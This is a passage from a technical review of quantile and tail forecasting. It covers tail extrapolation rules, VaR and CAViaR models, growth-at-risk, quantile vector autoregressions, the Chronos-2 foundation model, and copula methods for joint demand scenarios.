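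De Leon and colleagues found much less benefit from joint estimation. They applied a similar prior to their echo state network and compared joint with separate fits on eight kinds of artificial series, using two error distributions. Each comparison used 500 observations for fitting and seven quantile levels from 0.05 to 0.95. The joint fits had the better average score in 9 of 16 comparisons, but every interval for the difference included zero. The differences ranged from about 0.3% in favour of joint estimation to 1.8% against it, with the worst results on a series that changed regime. Joint estimation reduced the number of quantile crossings from 25 to 1 under one error distribution, and neither method produced any under the other.

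Differences in method help reconcile the two studies. De Leon and colleagues used shrinkage in both the joint and the separate fits, which removes the largest source of the gain in the euro-area study. They also sorted the quantiles before scoring them, and seven widely spaced quantiles are less likely to cross than 19. Their intervals do not rule out a small benefit from joint estimation, since they simulated each kind of series only once and 11 of the 32 fits did not meet the study's own standards for numerical convergence. Kohns and Szendrei give no standard errors for the differences in their table. A forecaster using separate quantile regressions should probably add shrinkage and sort the results first, and turn to joint estimation when the coefficients matter or the quantile levels are closely spaced.

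### Beyond the outermost level

A model fitted at quantile levels up to 0.95 needs a separate rule for the tail above 0.95. De Leon and colleagues interpolate linearly between fitted levels and leave the choice of tail rule to each application.

The crudest rule sets every quantile above the highest level on the grid equal to the quantile at that level. This does little harm to a score computed on the grid, but it is dangerous in a simulation. If neither shop's simulated demand can exceed its 0.95 quantile, the simulated total cannot exceed the sum of those two quantiles, although the true total may.

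An exponential tail assumes that the probability of exceeding a value falls by the same proportion for each further unit. Two fitted quantiles are enough to set the rate. With levels 0.90 and 0.95,

$$Q(\tau)=Q(0.95)+s\,\ln\frac{0.05}{1-\tau},\qquad s=\frac{Q(0.95)-Q(0.90)}{\ln 2}.$$

Every halving of the exceedance probability then adds the same distance to the quantile. For heavy-tailed data the distance should grow, and extreme value theory supplies a family of tails that allows it. Above a high threshold $u$, the excesses of most common distributions approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

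$$P(Y>u+x\mid Y>u)=\Big(1+\frac{\xi x}{\sigma}\Big)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The scale is $\sigma$, and the shape $\xi$ is larger for heavier tails. As $\xi$ approaches zero, the tail becomes exponential. If outcomes exceed the threshold with probability $p$, solving for the quantile gives

$$Q(\tau)=u+\frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\Big(\frac{p}{1-\tau}\Big)^{\xi}-1\right].$$

The next table shows each rule applied to the true 0.90 and 0.95 quantiles of a Student t and a normal distribution. The Pareto rule uses the 0.90 quantile as its threshold and sets $\xi=1/3$, which is the right value for the Student t but not for the normal.

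| Rule | Normal, 99% | Normal, 99.9% | Student t (3 df), 99% | Student t (3 df), 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quantile | 2.33 | 3.09 | 4.54 | 10.21 |
| Constant | 1.64 | 1.64 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| Exponential | 2.49 | 3.70 | 4.01 | 6.39 |
| Generalised Pareto, $\xi=1/3$ | 2.90 | 6.37 | 4.82 | 11.66 |

The exponential rule is fairly accurate at 99% for both distributions. At 99.9% it is much too low for the Student t, while the Pareto rule is much too high for the normal. The result at 99.9% therefore depends heavily on the shape $\xi$, which is hard to estimate. About 50 of 1,000 days exceed a 0.95 quantile, and with 50 exceedances a maximum-likelihood estimate of $\xi=1/3$ has a standard error of about 0.19. Using 0.2 instead of 1/3 lowers the estimated 99.9% quantile of the Student t from 11.7 to 8.9, and using 0.5 raises it to 17.2.

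Engle and Manganelli add two objections to extreme value methods for VaR. The approximation can be very poor at common levels such as 5%, which are not extreme enough. Basic versions assume independent draws from one distribution, so the forecast does not respond to current volatility. McNeil and Frey addressed the second problem in 2000 with a two-step method. They fit a GARCH model, divide each return by its forecast standard deviation, and fit the generalised Pareto distribution to the largest of these standardised losses. They then multiply the resulting quantile by tomorrow's forecast standard deviation to get the VaR forecast. Engle and Manganelli consider this an improvement, though it still assumes that only the scale of returns changes over time.

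### Direct quantiles or a full distribution

Modelling quantiles directly is useful because the tails may behave differently from the rest of the distribution. *Words Matter* (2025) adds that quantile regression is robust to outliers. If an observation is already below the fitted 5% line, moving it further down doesn't change the line, whereas the same observation can greatly affect a model based on squared returns. The advantages of modelling the full distribution instead are that every observation helps to estimate the tail, the quantiles cannot cross, and all quantile levels are available if the forecaster later needs to simulate.

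For VaR, Engle and Manganelli provide only limited evidence that the tail may follow its own process, which would contradict GARCH. They infer this because different CAViaR equations performed best at 1% and 5%. However, they compared four CAViaR equations only with one another, not with a conventionally estimated GARCH model. Over 500 test days, a correct 1% VaR should be exceeded on only about five days, so the difference in which equation performed best could partly be chance.

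Later comparisons change both the model and the data. Lacava says GARCH-type models generally forecast well but are very sensitive to the assumed distribution, and cites two studies in which extended CAViaR models beat both GARCH and standard CAViaR. One study added overnight returns, and the other added the gap between the day's highest and lowest prices. Lacava also cites evidence that volatility measured from intraday prices improves VaR forecasts in both kinds of model. The extra data may therefore explain more of the gains than modelling quantiles directly does.

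The same dispute has been livelier in macroeconomics, where data are much scarcer. Growth-at-risk is usually the 5% quantile of future GDP growth. Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone made the idea popular in 2019 with a quantile regression of US growth on current growth and an index of financial conditions:

$$Q_\tau(\text{growth}_{t+h})=\alpha_\tau+\beta_\tau\,\text{conditions}_t+\gamma_\tau\,\text{growth}_t .$$

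Research has found that tighter financial conditions sharply lower the bottom quantiles and barely move the top ones. But fifty years of quarterly data contain about ten observations in the lowest 5%, or roughly three per coefficient, and the rule of thumb is 30 per coefficient.

A symmetric distribution can produce the same pattern if its mean falls when its volatility rises. If growth in calm times is normally distributed with a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, its 5% and 95% quantiles are −1.3% and 5.3%. If stress lowers the mean to 0.5% and raises the standard deviation to 2.9 percentage points, the 5% quantile drops to −4.3% and the 95% quantile stays at 5.3%. Adrian and colleagues' finding is therefore compatible with either approach, and only comparing their forecasts can show which is better.

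Brownlees and Souza (2021) compared quantile regressions with GARCH models for 24 OECD countries and found similar out-of-sample performance, with GARCH slightly ahead if anything. Carriero, Clark and Marcellino (2020) forecast current-quarter US growth from many monthly and weekly indicators. *MIDAS-QR with 2-Dimensional Structure* (2024) reports that their Bayesian regression with changing volatility and their Bayesian quantile regression both beat simple quantile regression. Both use priors to restrain their coefficients, which fits the euro-area result that shrinkage alone brought most of the gain. With so few tail observations, regularisation seems to matter more than the choice between quantile regression and a volatility model.

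Plagborg-Møller and colleagues argued in 2020 that little about the distribution of growth can be predicted beyond its mean. Studies that smooth coefficients across quantile levels partly support this. Kohns and Szendrei estimate that a shock to financial stress persistently lowers both the median and the bottom quantiles of euro-area industrial production, whereas fitting each quantile separately shows no significant effect at the median. Part of the apparent tail effect may therefore be a shift of the whole distribution, although their estimated effect is still larger in the lower tail. *Fused LASSO as Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* similarly finds that the effect of US financial conditions varies across quantile levels, while that of current growth does not.

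The choice of predictor also depends on the horizon. *Non-stationary Financial Risk Factors and Macroeconomic Vulnerability for the UK* (Varga and Szendrei, 2024) compares several indices of financial stress. Those built from common factors did well at short horizons, but an index designed to detect stress in several markets at once did better a year ahead.

Some recent work aims to get the hit rate right. *Robust Econometrics for Growth-at-Risk* (2025) proposes an estimator for scarce tail data. Its out-of-sample quantiles have hit rates close to the stated level, and closer than the existing method's. *Calibrated quantile prediction for Growth-at-Risk* (2024) uses conformal prediction, which adjusts the output of any quantile model. In its standard form, the forecaster sets aside some quarters and records how far growth fell below the forecast 5% quantile in each (a negative number if it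 stayed above). With 40 quarters, the forecaster subtracts the second-largest of these shortfalls from the next forecast quantile. Growth should then fall below the adjusted quantile at most 5% of the time.

The method needs at least 19 quarters set aside for a 5% quantile, and with only 19 the correction equals the largest shortfall among them. Its guarantee also requires that the next quarter could equally well have come at any point among the quarters set aside. A financial crisis after a long calm period breaks that condition, and growth-at-risk forecasts are meant to anticipate such crises.

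## Letting one series' past inform another's quantiles

Growth-at-risk models forecast the quantiles of GDP growth partly from past values of a financial conditions index. A forecaster with ten related series can similarly let each one's quantiles depend on the history of the other nine. People call such a model multivariate, but in most cases it produces a marginal forecast for each series, based on more information, rather than a joint forecast.

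Suppose that series A partly follows series B with a delay of one day:

$$A_t=0.5\,B_{t-1}+e_t,\qquad B_t=u_t,$$

where $e_t$ and $u_t$ are standard normal and independent of earlier days. A forecaster who ignores the past of both series puts the 95% quantile of A at 1.84 every day. With B's last value the forecast becomes $0.5B_{t-1}+1.645$, and the expected pinball loss is 11% lower. This better forecast and its expected loss are the same whatever the correlation between $e_t$ and $u_t$, but the correlation determines how often the two series are extreme together. If it is zero, both exceed their 95% forecasts on 0.25% of days. If it is 0.5, they do so on 1.2% of days.

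In finance, two stocks often fall sharply on the same day, although neither one's past returns help much to forecast the other's future returns. When researchers compare "multivariate" with "univariate" models by pinball loss, they measure only what the other series' past adds to each marginal forecast.

### Testing for a link in the tails

Before building a larger model, a forecaster can check whether large losses in one series tend to precede large losses in another. Han, Linton and colleagues (2016), in *The Cross-Quantilogram*, propose a correlation for this purpose. Call an outcome below its quantile a hit. The cross-quantilogram at lag $k$ is the correlation between hits in one series and hits $k$ days earlier in the other:

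$$\rho(k)=\operatorname{corr}\big(\mathbf 1\{y_{1,t}<q_{1,t}\},\;\mathbf 1\{y_{2,t-k}<q_{2,t-k}\}\big).$$

The two quantiles can have different levels, so one can also check whether crashes in one series precede booms in the other. Because hits are only zeros and ones, the measure works even when the series have such heavy tails that they have no finite variance.

If both quantiles have level $\tau$ and the cross-quantilogram is $\rho$, the probability of a hit in the first series after a hit in the second is $\tau+\rho(1-\tau)$. At the 5% level, a cross-quantilogram of 0.1 raises this probability from 5% to 14.5%. Lacava computed the measure for 29 stocks in the Dow Jones index from 2008 to 2025, at the 5% level and a lag of one day. Every value was positive, and some were above 0.1.

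Such values alone do not show that one stock's past improves the forecast for another. Suppose that the market alternates between long calm spells with no large losses and equally long turbulent spells in which each stock has a 10% chance of a hit every day, independently of the others. A hit in one stock reveals that the spell is turbulent, so the chance of a hit in any other stock the next day is 10%, and the cross-quantilogram is 0.05. But the second stock's own recent returns also reveal the turbulence, so a CAViaR or GARCH model of that stock alone would already have raised its VaR.

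Han and colleagues therefore allow conditional quantiles in the formula. The forecaster first fits each series' quantile by quantile regression on whatever predictors seem relevant, such as its own past returns and volatility, and then correlates the resulting hits. A correlation that remains after these controls is much better evidence that the other series adds predictive information.

If the hits are independent, the estimate from 1,000 days has a standard error of about 0.03. At the 5% level, the data contain about 2.5 joint hits when the true value is zero and 7 when it is 0.1, so the estimate rests on very few days. Dependence over time and errors in the fitted quantiles both change the standard error. Han and colleagues get confidence intervals from a stationary bootstrap, which resamples blocks of consecutive days with random lengths. To test $p$ lags at once, they recommend the Box–Ljung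 statistic

$$T(T+2)\sum_{k=1}^{p}\frac{\hat\rho(k)^2}{T-k}.$$

Anyone who tries many quantile levels and reports only the strongest result can easily find links by chance. A test based on the largest value of the statistic over a range of levels corrects for this, but not for trying many pairs of series. Ten series form 90 ordered pairs, of which four or five on average would appear significant at the 5% level even if no links existed.

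### A vector autoregression for VaR

CAViaR forecasts a series' VaR from its own last return and its own last VaR. White, Kim and Manganelli extended it to several series in *VAR for VaR* (2015). The symmetric version for two series, with VaR as a positive number, is

$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{VaR}_{1,t}&=c_1+a_{11}|r_{1,t-1}|+a_{12}|r_{2,t-1}|+b_{11}\mathrm{VaR}_{1,t-1}+b_{12}\mathrm{VaR}_{2,t-1},\\ \mathrm{VaR}_{2,t}&=c_2+a_{21}|r_{1,t-1}|+a_{22}|r_{2,t-1}|+b_{21}\mathrm{VaR}_{1,t-1}+b_{22}\mathrm{VaR}_{2,t-1}.\end{aligned}$$

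Risk can pass from the second series to the first in two ways. A large move in the second series acts through $a_{12}$, while a high VaR for that series acts through $b_{12}$, even on a day when its price does not move. If both coefficients are zero, the first equation is ordinary CAViaR, so testing for these spillovers means testing whether both are zero.

For example, suppose each series' VaR has coefficients of 0.2 on its own previous absolute return and 0.8 on its own previous VaR, and coefficients of 0.1 and 0.05 on the other series' previous absolute return and VaR. A 4% move in the second series, compared with no move, raises its own VaR by 0.80 percentage points the next day and the first series' VaR by 0.40. If later returns are unaffected, the increases a day later are 0.66 and 0.36. Without the cross-series coefficient on VaR, the first series' increase on that later day would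 be 0.32.

The forecaster estimates the coefficients by minimising the sum of the two pinball losses. The equations must be estimated jointly because the first includes the second series' value at risk (VaR), which is unobserved. The model has been applied to 230 financial institutions, each paired with a market index. Each fit covers one quantile level, so the model gives tomorrow's VaR for both series but no distribution from which to simulate the day after.

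### Quantile vector autoregression

A quantile vector autoregression (QVAR) replaces the unobserved past VaRs with past values of the series themselves. With $n$ series and $p$ lags, the equation for series $i$ is

$$Q_{i,t}(\tau)=\theta_{0i}(\tau)+\sum_{j=1}^{p}\sum_{l=1}^{n}\theta_{li}^{(j)}(\tau)\,y_{l,t-j}.$$

Adding the other series' lags to Koenker and Xiao's quantile autoregression lets their past inform each series' quantiles. The forecaster can fit each series' equation separately at each quantile level, and each forecast is marginal, meaning that it gives a quantile of one series alone.

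Chavleishvili and Manganelli, in *Forecasting and Stress Testing with Quantile Vector Autoregression* (2024), put the series in an order and let same-period values enter. With two series and one lag, the equations are

$$\begin{aligned}Q_{1,t}(\tau)&=\omega_1(\tau)+\alpha_{11}(\tau)\,y_{1,t-1}+\alpha_{12}(\tau)\,y_{2,t-1},\\ Q_{2,t}(\tau\mid y_{1,t})&=\omega_2(\tau)+\delta(\tau)\,y_{1,t}+\alpha_{21}(\tau)\,y_{1,t-1}+\alpha_{22}(\tau)\,y_{2,t-1}.\end{aligned}$$

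The extra term makes this a model of the joint distribution. Because $\delta$ can vary with the quantile level, the link between the series can be stronger in one tail than in the other. But the second equation gives no direct forecast, since nobody knows $y_{1,t}$ the night before. The forecaster has to simulate the first series to get quantiles for the second.

The order of the series also matters. A macroeconomist might put industrial production first and financial stress second, assuming that markets react to production within the month but production responds to markets only later. Reversing the order generally gives a different model, because a linear quantile equation for the second series given the first doesn't imply a linear one for the first given the second, though it does when the series are jointly normal.

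### Simulating by drawing quantile levels

Either kind of QVAR can generate sample paths. Ando, Hoshino and Tsay (2026), in *Quantile Vector Autoregression without Crossing*, write the model with lagged terms only as

$$y_{i,t}=\theta_{0i}(U_{i,t})+\sum_{j=1}^{p}\sum_{l=1}^{n}\theta_{li}^{(j)}(U_{i,t})\,y_{l,t-j},$$

where each $U_{i,t}$ is uniform between 0 and 1. To simulate, the forecaster draws one level per series, looks up the coefficients at those levels, computes tomorrow's values, and treats them as data for the day after. Many repetitions give the quantiles at any horizon. This avoids the error of chaining, which uses the same level every day.

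The forecaster has to supply the copula, which is the joint distribution of the levels across series, because the equations don't determine it. Ando and colleagues allow any dependence across series, but assume that the levels are independent from one day to the next and that the copula is the same every day. If two series have jointly normal shocks with correlation 0.5, drawing their levels independently would produce joint extremes much too rarely, even though every marginal forecast one step ahead would still be correct. Over several steps, the marginal forecasts can also be wrong, because tomorrow's values of both series enter the next day's equations.

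The ordered model needs no separate copula. Its second equation includes the first series' value that day, so if the equation is right, the second series' quantile level is uniform whatever that value is. Drawing the levels independently then produces the correct dependence. For the two normal series, the second equation would be $0.5\,y_{1,t}+0.866\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$, and the correlation comes from its first term.

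A copula that stays constant over time is a strong assumption for tail forecasts. Many people want a joint model because they suspect that series move together more closely in a crisis. With a fixed copula, a lag-only QVAR can produce this only indirectly, through the effect of past values on each series' quantiles.

Instead of drawing the levels, the forecaster can fix them to create a stress scenario. The following made-up equations for monthly growth $g$ and a stress index $s$ show how this works:

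| Quantile | Growth | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $0.2+0.3g_{t-1}-0.2s_{t-1}$ | $0.8s_{t-1}$ |
| Bad tail (0.05 for growth, 0.95 for stress) | $-1.5+0.3g_{t-1}-1.0s_{t-1}$ | $1.0+0.8s_{t-1}$ |

Both series start at zero. If both follow their medians in the first month, growth is 0.2% and stress stays at zero, so the 0.05 quantile of growth in the second month is −1.44%. If stress instead rises to its 0.95 quantile of 1 in the first month, the 0.05 quantile of growth in the second month drops to −2.44%. The same rise in stress lowers median growth by only 0.2 points.

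A scenario's probability can be far lower than the quantile level it uses. If one series is held at its 0.05 quantile for six months, the chance of a run at least that bad, with all six draws at 0.05 or lower, is one in 64 million. Scenarios based on past crises are easier to interpret. Ando and colleagues use such scenarios for daily returns of US exchange-traded funds, comparing responses under the conditions of 2008 and the COVID-19 pandemic with those in a quiet period. Replaying a crisis requires finding the quantile level of each past outcome. If the fitted quantiles cross, an outcome may correspond to several levels.

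### What the extra coefficients cost

With ten series and two lags, each QVAR equation has 21 coefficients, one for the constant and 20 for the lagged values. The ten equations therefore have 210 coefficients per quantile level, or 3,990 for the 19 levels from 0.05 to 0.95. A VAR for the mean has 210 in all. The multivariate CAViaR for ten series also has 210 per level, because each equation contains a constant, ten absolute returns and ten past VaRs. Under the rule of thumb of 30 tail observations per coefficient, each equation at the 5% level would need 12,600 days of data, about 50 years of trading.

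How informative must the other series be to repay this? With $k$ extra coefficients and $n$ observations, estimation error raises the expected pinball loss by approximately

$$\frac{k\,\tau(1-\tau)}{2n\,f(q)},$$

where $f(q)$ is the density at the quantile. This must be less than what the extra predictors save. For normal data, predictors that explain a share $R^2$ of the remaining variance reduce the loss by a factor of $\sqrt{1-R^2}$. With 1,000 days, setting the cost equal to the saving gives these break-even values of $R^2$:

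| Added to the equation | Mean | 95% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One combined predictor | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| 18 lagged values (nine other series, two lags) | 1.8% | 7.6% | 21% |

The same 18 lagged values could improve a forecast of the mean but worsen forecasts of the tails. For daily stock returns, lagged correlations are usually below 0.1, which corresponds to an $R^2$ below 1%. Correlations this weak can justify including one well-chosen predictor at the 95% level, but not 18 separate ones.

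These calculations assume that the other series only shift the distribution. If they also predict its spread, forecasts of the tail quantiles can improve more. Heavy tails increase the estimation error from adding predictors, while shrinkage reduces it. The comparison between one predictor and 18 probably holds more widely than the exact percentages.

### Ordering the quantiles and dropping lags

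Ando and colleagues address both crossing and the number of coefficients. Their method for preventing crossing is easiest to see with one series and one lag. Suppose that past values always lie between $l$ and $u$. A straight quantile line is then a weighted average of its values at the two ends:

$$Q(\tau\mid y)=(1-c)\,Q(\tau\mid l)+c\,Q(\tau\mid u),\qquad c=\frac{y-l}{u-l}.$$

If the quantiles are in the right order at both ends, they are in order everywhere between those ends, because both weights are positive. The forecaster therefore estimates the two end functions under the constraint that both increase with $\tau$, then converts them back into ordinary coefficients.

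With $N$ lagged values, the two ends become the $N+1$ corners of a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle. The simplex must enclose every possible combination of past values, so the bounds on those values must be finite and known. Ando and colleagues suggest using the smallest and largest observations as bounds. They acknowledge that the true coefficients must also keep the quantiles in order at the corners, which may lie outside the range of the data. They also acknowledge that other ways of preventing crossing usually avoid this assumption.

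The suggested coordinates put the corners far outside the range of the data. Each corner except the first sets one lagged value to its minimum plus $N$ times its range. If ten series of returns all lie between −10% and 10% and the model has two lags, $N$ is 20, and the method requires the quantiles to be in order on the day after some series has returned 390%.

Preventing quantiles from crossing limits how much the coefficients can differ between levels. Suppose that after a day of zero returns the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles are 3.3 points apart. In a model with one lagged value, its coefficient can fall by up to 0.33 between those levels before the quantiles cross at a lagged return of 10%. With 20 lagged values, a single coefficient can fall by only 3.3/390, or about 0.008, if the others are the same at both levels. But when volatility spills over, a loss in one series lowers another's 0.05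 quantile and raises its 0.95 quantile, so the coefficient has to fall between the two levels.

Ando and colleagues point out that a few extreme observations make the restriction tighter. They suggest that a user could enclose only the central 5% to 95% of past values, but the quantiles could then cross outside that region. This is awkward for tail forecasting, because the days after a crash are the ones that matter. Simulated paths can also leave the enclosed region, and the quantiles are then no longer guaranteed to stay in order.

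To reduce the number of coefficients, they add a penalty called SCAD (smoothly clipped absolute deviation). It pushes small coefficients to zero but stops increasing for large ones, so strong effects are not shrunk in large samples. They choose its strength with a Bayesian information criterion, which balances fit against the number of coefficients that remain. They prove that this procedure finds the correct set of lags in large samples.

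The penalty on each lag depends on the root mean square of its effect across all quantile levels. An effect of 0.3 that exists only below level 0.05 counts no more than an effect of 0.067 at every level, so the method could drop a lag that matters only in the tail. If it keeps three lagged values, refitting with only those would bring the farthest corner in from 390% to 50% and allow a single coefficient to fall by 0.066.

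### Group attention in Chronos-2

Chronos-2, the time series foundation model from Amazon, estimates no coefficients from the user's data. Its 120 million parameters are fixed in advance, and it infers how the series are related from the history it receives. The model cuts each series into patches of 16 time steps and turns every patch into a vector of numbers. It then alternates between two kinds of layer. Time attention combines the patches of one series. Group attention combines patches from different series at the same position in time, and in simplified form it computes

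$$h'_{i}=h_i+\sum_{j\in \text{group}(i)}w_{ij}\,V h_{j},$$

where $h_i$ is the vector for series $i$, $V$ is a matrix learned in training, and the weights $w_{ij}$ are positive, sum to one and depend on the vectors themselves. A series can thus draw heavily on a second series and ignore a third.

In *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026), the user decides which series belong to a group. Giving each series its own group stops all exchange between them, so the same model can be compared with and without the other series. Real data with many related series are scarce, so the developers created multivariate training data by mixing artificial series, some at the same time step and some with delays. The model outputs 21 quantiles per series and time step, from 0.01 to 0.99, and the paper states that these are marginal forecasts only.

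On fev-bench, a collection of 100 forecasting tasks, group attention raised the model's win rate against other models by 10.7 percentage points. Its skill score, the average reduction in error compared with repeating the last season, rose by 4.1 points. The developers also trained a version without group attention from the start. Its skill score for quantile forecasts was 43.6%, compared with 46.9% for the full model at the same stage of training, so group attention reduced the loss by about 6%.

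These figures mix information from other target series with information from covariates, which only some tasks include. Covariates are extra series that the user supplies but does not need forecasts for. In an earlier report, *Chronos-2*, Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2025) separate the tasks. Group attention brought the largest gains on 42 tasks with covariates. On 26 tasks with several targets and no covariates, the gains were modest, and Chronos-2 without group attention already beat Toto-1.0, a model built for multivariate series. They suggest that a long enough history of one series may already contain much of what the related series could add.

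Many covariates also describe the future. A shop's planned promotions and the dates of public holidays are known in advance, and other shops' past sales can't replace that information. In the 2026 paper's test on 1,582 German river basins, adding weather data raised the median accuracy score from 0.15 to 0.68, where 1 is a perfect fit. But the model received the actual weather for the year it was forecasting, so the result measures how well it links rain to river flow.

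Two applications in the 2026 paper test co-forecast targets alone. For respiratory infections in 31 European countries, forecasting the countries together gave a better interval score than using the same model on each country separately. For 110 components of German consumer prices, separate forecasts were about as good as standard statistical methods, while forecasting related products together beat the best of those methods on most items. The second test measured only the squared error of point forecasts, so it doesn't show that the tails improved. The paper also reports a notable benefit from sharing information between series on a benchmark with mostly short histories.

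### Tests in financial markets

Lacava's component CAViaR avoids the large number of coefficients by combining the other stocks into one predictor. It splits a stock's VaR into its own risk and a spillover:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_{i,t}=q^{\text{own}}_{i,t}+q^{\text{spill}}_{i,t},\qquad q^{\text{spill}}_{i,t}=\varphi_1\,q^{\text{spill}}_{i,t-1}+\varphi_2\sum_j w_{ij}\mathrm{VaR}_{j,t-1}.$$

The part of stock $i$'s quantile that depends on its own past follows a CAViaR equation. An algorithm adds the other stocks $j$ one at a time, each time choosing the one whose past return most improves a linear forecast of stock $i$'s return. It then weights the chosen stocks using principal components, a method that finds the combination of series that captures the most shared variation.

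The estimates of $\varphi_1$ were zero to three decimal places, so the spillover was a multiple of the other stocks' weighted VaR from the day before. The multiple was positive, and the spillover made up from roughly 20% of total VaR for Intel to 80% for the insurer Travelers. Lacava interprets the selected stocks as signs of structural economic links, but some choices are hard to reconcile with this, such as the retailer Home Depot as the only source for Goldman Sachs. The VaRs of large US stocks all rise and fall with market volatility, so a weighted average of them may work mainly as a market volatility index.

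In the estimation sample, about 5% of returns fell below the 5% VaR both with and without the spillover part, so hit rates give no reason to prefer either model. The out-of-sample test covers 11 stocks over 470 days. It scores VaR forecasts jointly with forecasts of the average loss beyond VaR, and keeps every model that is not statistically distinguishable from the best. Only spillover models stayed in this set for five stocks, only plain CAViaR models for four, and both kinds for two. Lacava's claim of superior forecasts is therefore too strong, and with about 24 exceedances per stock, some of the differences could be due to chance.

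Lacava also tried adding the combined predictor directly to the CAViaR equation and got implausible results, including a hit rate of 32% for Intel where it should have been 5%. He concludes that the simpler equation is misspecified. It seems at least as likely that the numerical search failed, because setting the new coefficient to zero would have recovered ordinary CAViaR, whose hit rate was close to 5%. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the split into two components is necessary.

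Das, Goyal and Yadav (2026) report much larger gains in *Multivariate Financial Forecasting using the Chronos Time Series Foundation Models*. They used Chronos-2 to forecast seven large US stocks and ten Treasury interest rates over one and three months. Forecasting related series together reduced the average percentage error from 8.4% to 7.1% for stocks and from 12.3% to 5.0% for rates. Mixing stocks with rates made the forecasts slightly worse.

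The improvement for interest rates is too good to accept without further checks. For the ten-year rate, the root mean squared error fell from 0.218 to 0.034 percentage points, which is less than the rate typically moves in a single day. The errors were smallest for the seven-year and ten-year rates, which have close neighbours on both sides, and largest for the three-month rate, which has a neighbour on only one side. Interpolating between the neighbours' actual future values would produce this pattern, and Chronos-2 accepts known future values as covariates. Das and colleagues checked only whether the model could have seen the data during training. Until someone rules out the use of actual future values, their stock results are doubtful too. They also scored only point forecasts, so even a sound result would be little evidence of accuracy in the tails.

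### When the other series are worth including

Another series helps most when it contains information the target series does not yet reflect, as financial conditions may for GDP growth. It can also help when the target's own history is short. If South opened two months ago, North's sales can show how demand responds to hot Saturdays before South has had many of its own. When all the series have long histories and react to the same news on the same day, as large stocks do, each one's recent volatility probably captures most of what the others could contribute to its VaR.

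It is sensible to model each series well on its own first, then compute a cross-quantilogram of the remaining hits. If the series still appear linked, adding one combined predictor is safer than adding every lag of every series. For Chronos-2, the 2026 paper warns that sharing information across unrelated series can make forecasts worse, and recommends comparing forecasts of past data with and without sharing. This comparison should use pinball loss at the quantile level that matters for the decision, since a gain in average accuracy may come entirely from the middle of the distribution.

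## Combining separate quantile forecasts into joint scenarios

Chronos-2 and most other models that share information across series still forecast each series separately, so the manager of the shared warehouse needs a further step to get a quantile of total demand. A common approach is to keep the marginal forecasts, estimate from past data how the series move together, and use that estimate to simulate all the series jointly. Weather forecasters have done this for two decades, and researchers now do it with time series foundation models.

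### From two sets of quantiles to one total

Suppose the two shops have these quantile forecasts for Saturday, in crates:

| Level | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 46 | 24 |
| 0.3 | 51 | 27 |
| 0.4 | 55 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 33 |
| 0.6 | 65 | 36 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 78 | 45 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 53 |

The forecaster first turns each quantile grid into a full distribution. Here that means interpolating linearly between levels and extending both tails with the exponential rule, which puts North's 0.95 quantile at 90 + 12 = 102 crates.

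The forecaster next converts each past outcome to a quantile level, using the forecast for that day. If North sold 74 crates on a day when its forecast was 70 at level 0.7 and 78 at level 0.8, that outcome's level is 0.75. If a shop's marginal forecasts are good, its levels will be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The third step is to estimate how the two shops' levels depend on each other. For a Gaussian copula, the forecaster converts every level $u$ to a normal score $z=\Phi^{-1}(u)$, so 0.75 becomes 0.67. The forecaster then computes the correlation between the shops' scores on the same days. Suppose this correlation is 0.6.

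To draw dependent levels for Saturday, the forecaster takes two independent standard normal numbers, $e_1$ and $e_2$, and sets

$$z_N=e_1,\qquad z_S=0.6\,e_1+0.8\,e_2,\qquad u_N=\Phi(z_N),\qquad u_S=\Phi(z_S).$$

The weight 0.8 is $\sqrt{1-0.6^2}$, which keeps the variance of $z_S$ at one. With more series, the weights come from the Cholesky factor of the correlation matrix, a triangular matrix that gives the correlation matrix when multiplied by its own transpose. Finally, each level goes through its shop's quantile function. Five draws give these scenarios (the crates come from unrounded levels):

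| $e_1$, $e_2$ | North's level | South's level | North | South | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, −1.0 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 70 | 27 | 97 |
| −1.2, 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 41 | 28 | 69 |
| 1.5, 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 97 | 55 | 152 |
| −0.3, 1.2 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 54 | 44 | 98 |
| 0.8, −0.1 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 77 | 38 | 115 |

Four of the five totals are at most 115 crates, so the estimated 0.8 quantile of the total is 115. The separate 0.8 quantiles add up to 123. The estimate for the total depends on how the North and South values are paired. Matching the same values largest with largest would raise it to 121, and matching them largest with smallest would lower it to 108.

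Five draws are far too few in practice. With $N$ draws, the true level of an estimated 0.95 quantile has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.05\times0.95/N}$, which is 2.2 percentage points for 100 draws and 0.2 for 10,000.

If the forecast also covers several days, the copula has to link every series on every day. Ten series over thirty days have 44,850 correlations. A common shortcut sets the correlation between series $i$ on day $h$ and series $j$ on day $h'$ to $r_{ij}\,\rho^{|h-h'|}$, which leaves 45 correlations between series and one coefficient for time. The shortcut gives North today and South tomorrow the same correlation as South today and North tomorrow, so it cannot describe one series leading another.

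### Past outcomes or past errors

Many methods use the rank of each outcome in its own history as its level, instead of computing the level from the old forecasts. This is convenient when nobody kept the forecasts, but it can measure the wrong dependence. Suppose half the variance of demand at each shop comes from a weekday pattern common to both, and the rest is independent. The raw correlation is then 0.5. If the marginal forecasts already include the weekday pattern, their errors are uncorrelated. For normal errors with equal variances, a copula with correlation 0.5 would then put the upper quantiles of total demand 22% too far above its mean.

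Levels taken from past forecasts avoid this but require rerunning or storing those forecasts. Both approaches assume that the series will depend on each other on Saturday as they did in the sample. The Gaussian copula also assumes a particular shape for this dependence, which matters most for joint extremes.

### Copying the order of real days

A forecaster can also take the dependence between series directly from data, without a formula. The methods come from meteorology, where a forecast usually starts as an ensemble, a set of runs of one weather model with different starting conditions or parameters. Raw ensembles tend to have systematic errors, so weather services correct the distribution for each place and variable separately, which removes the dependence between places.

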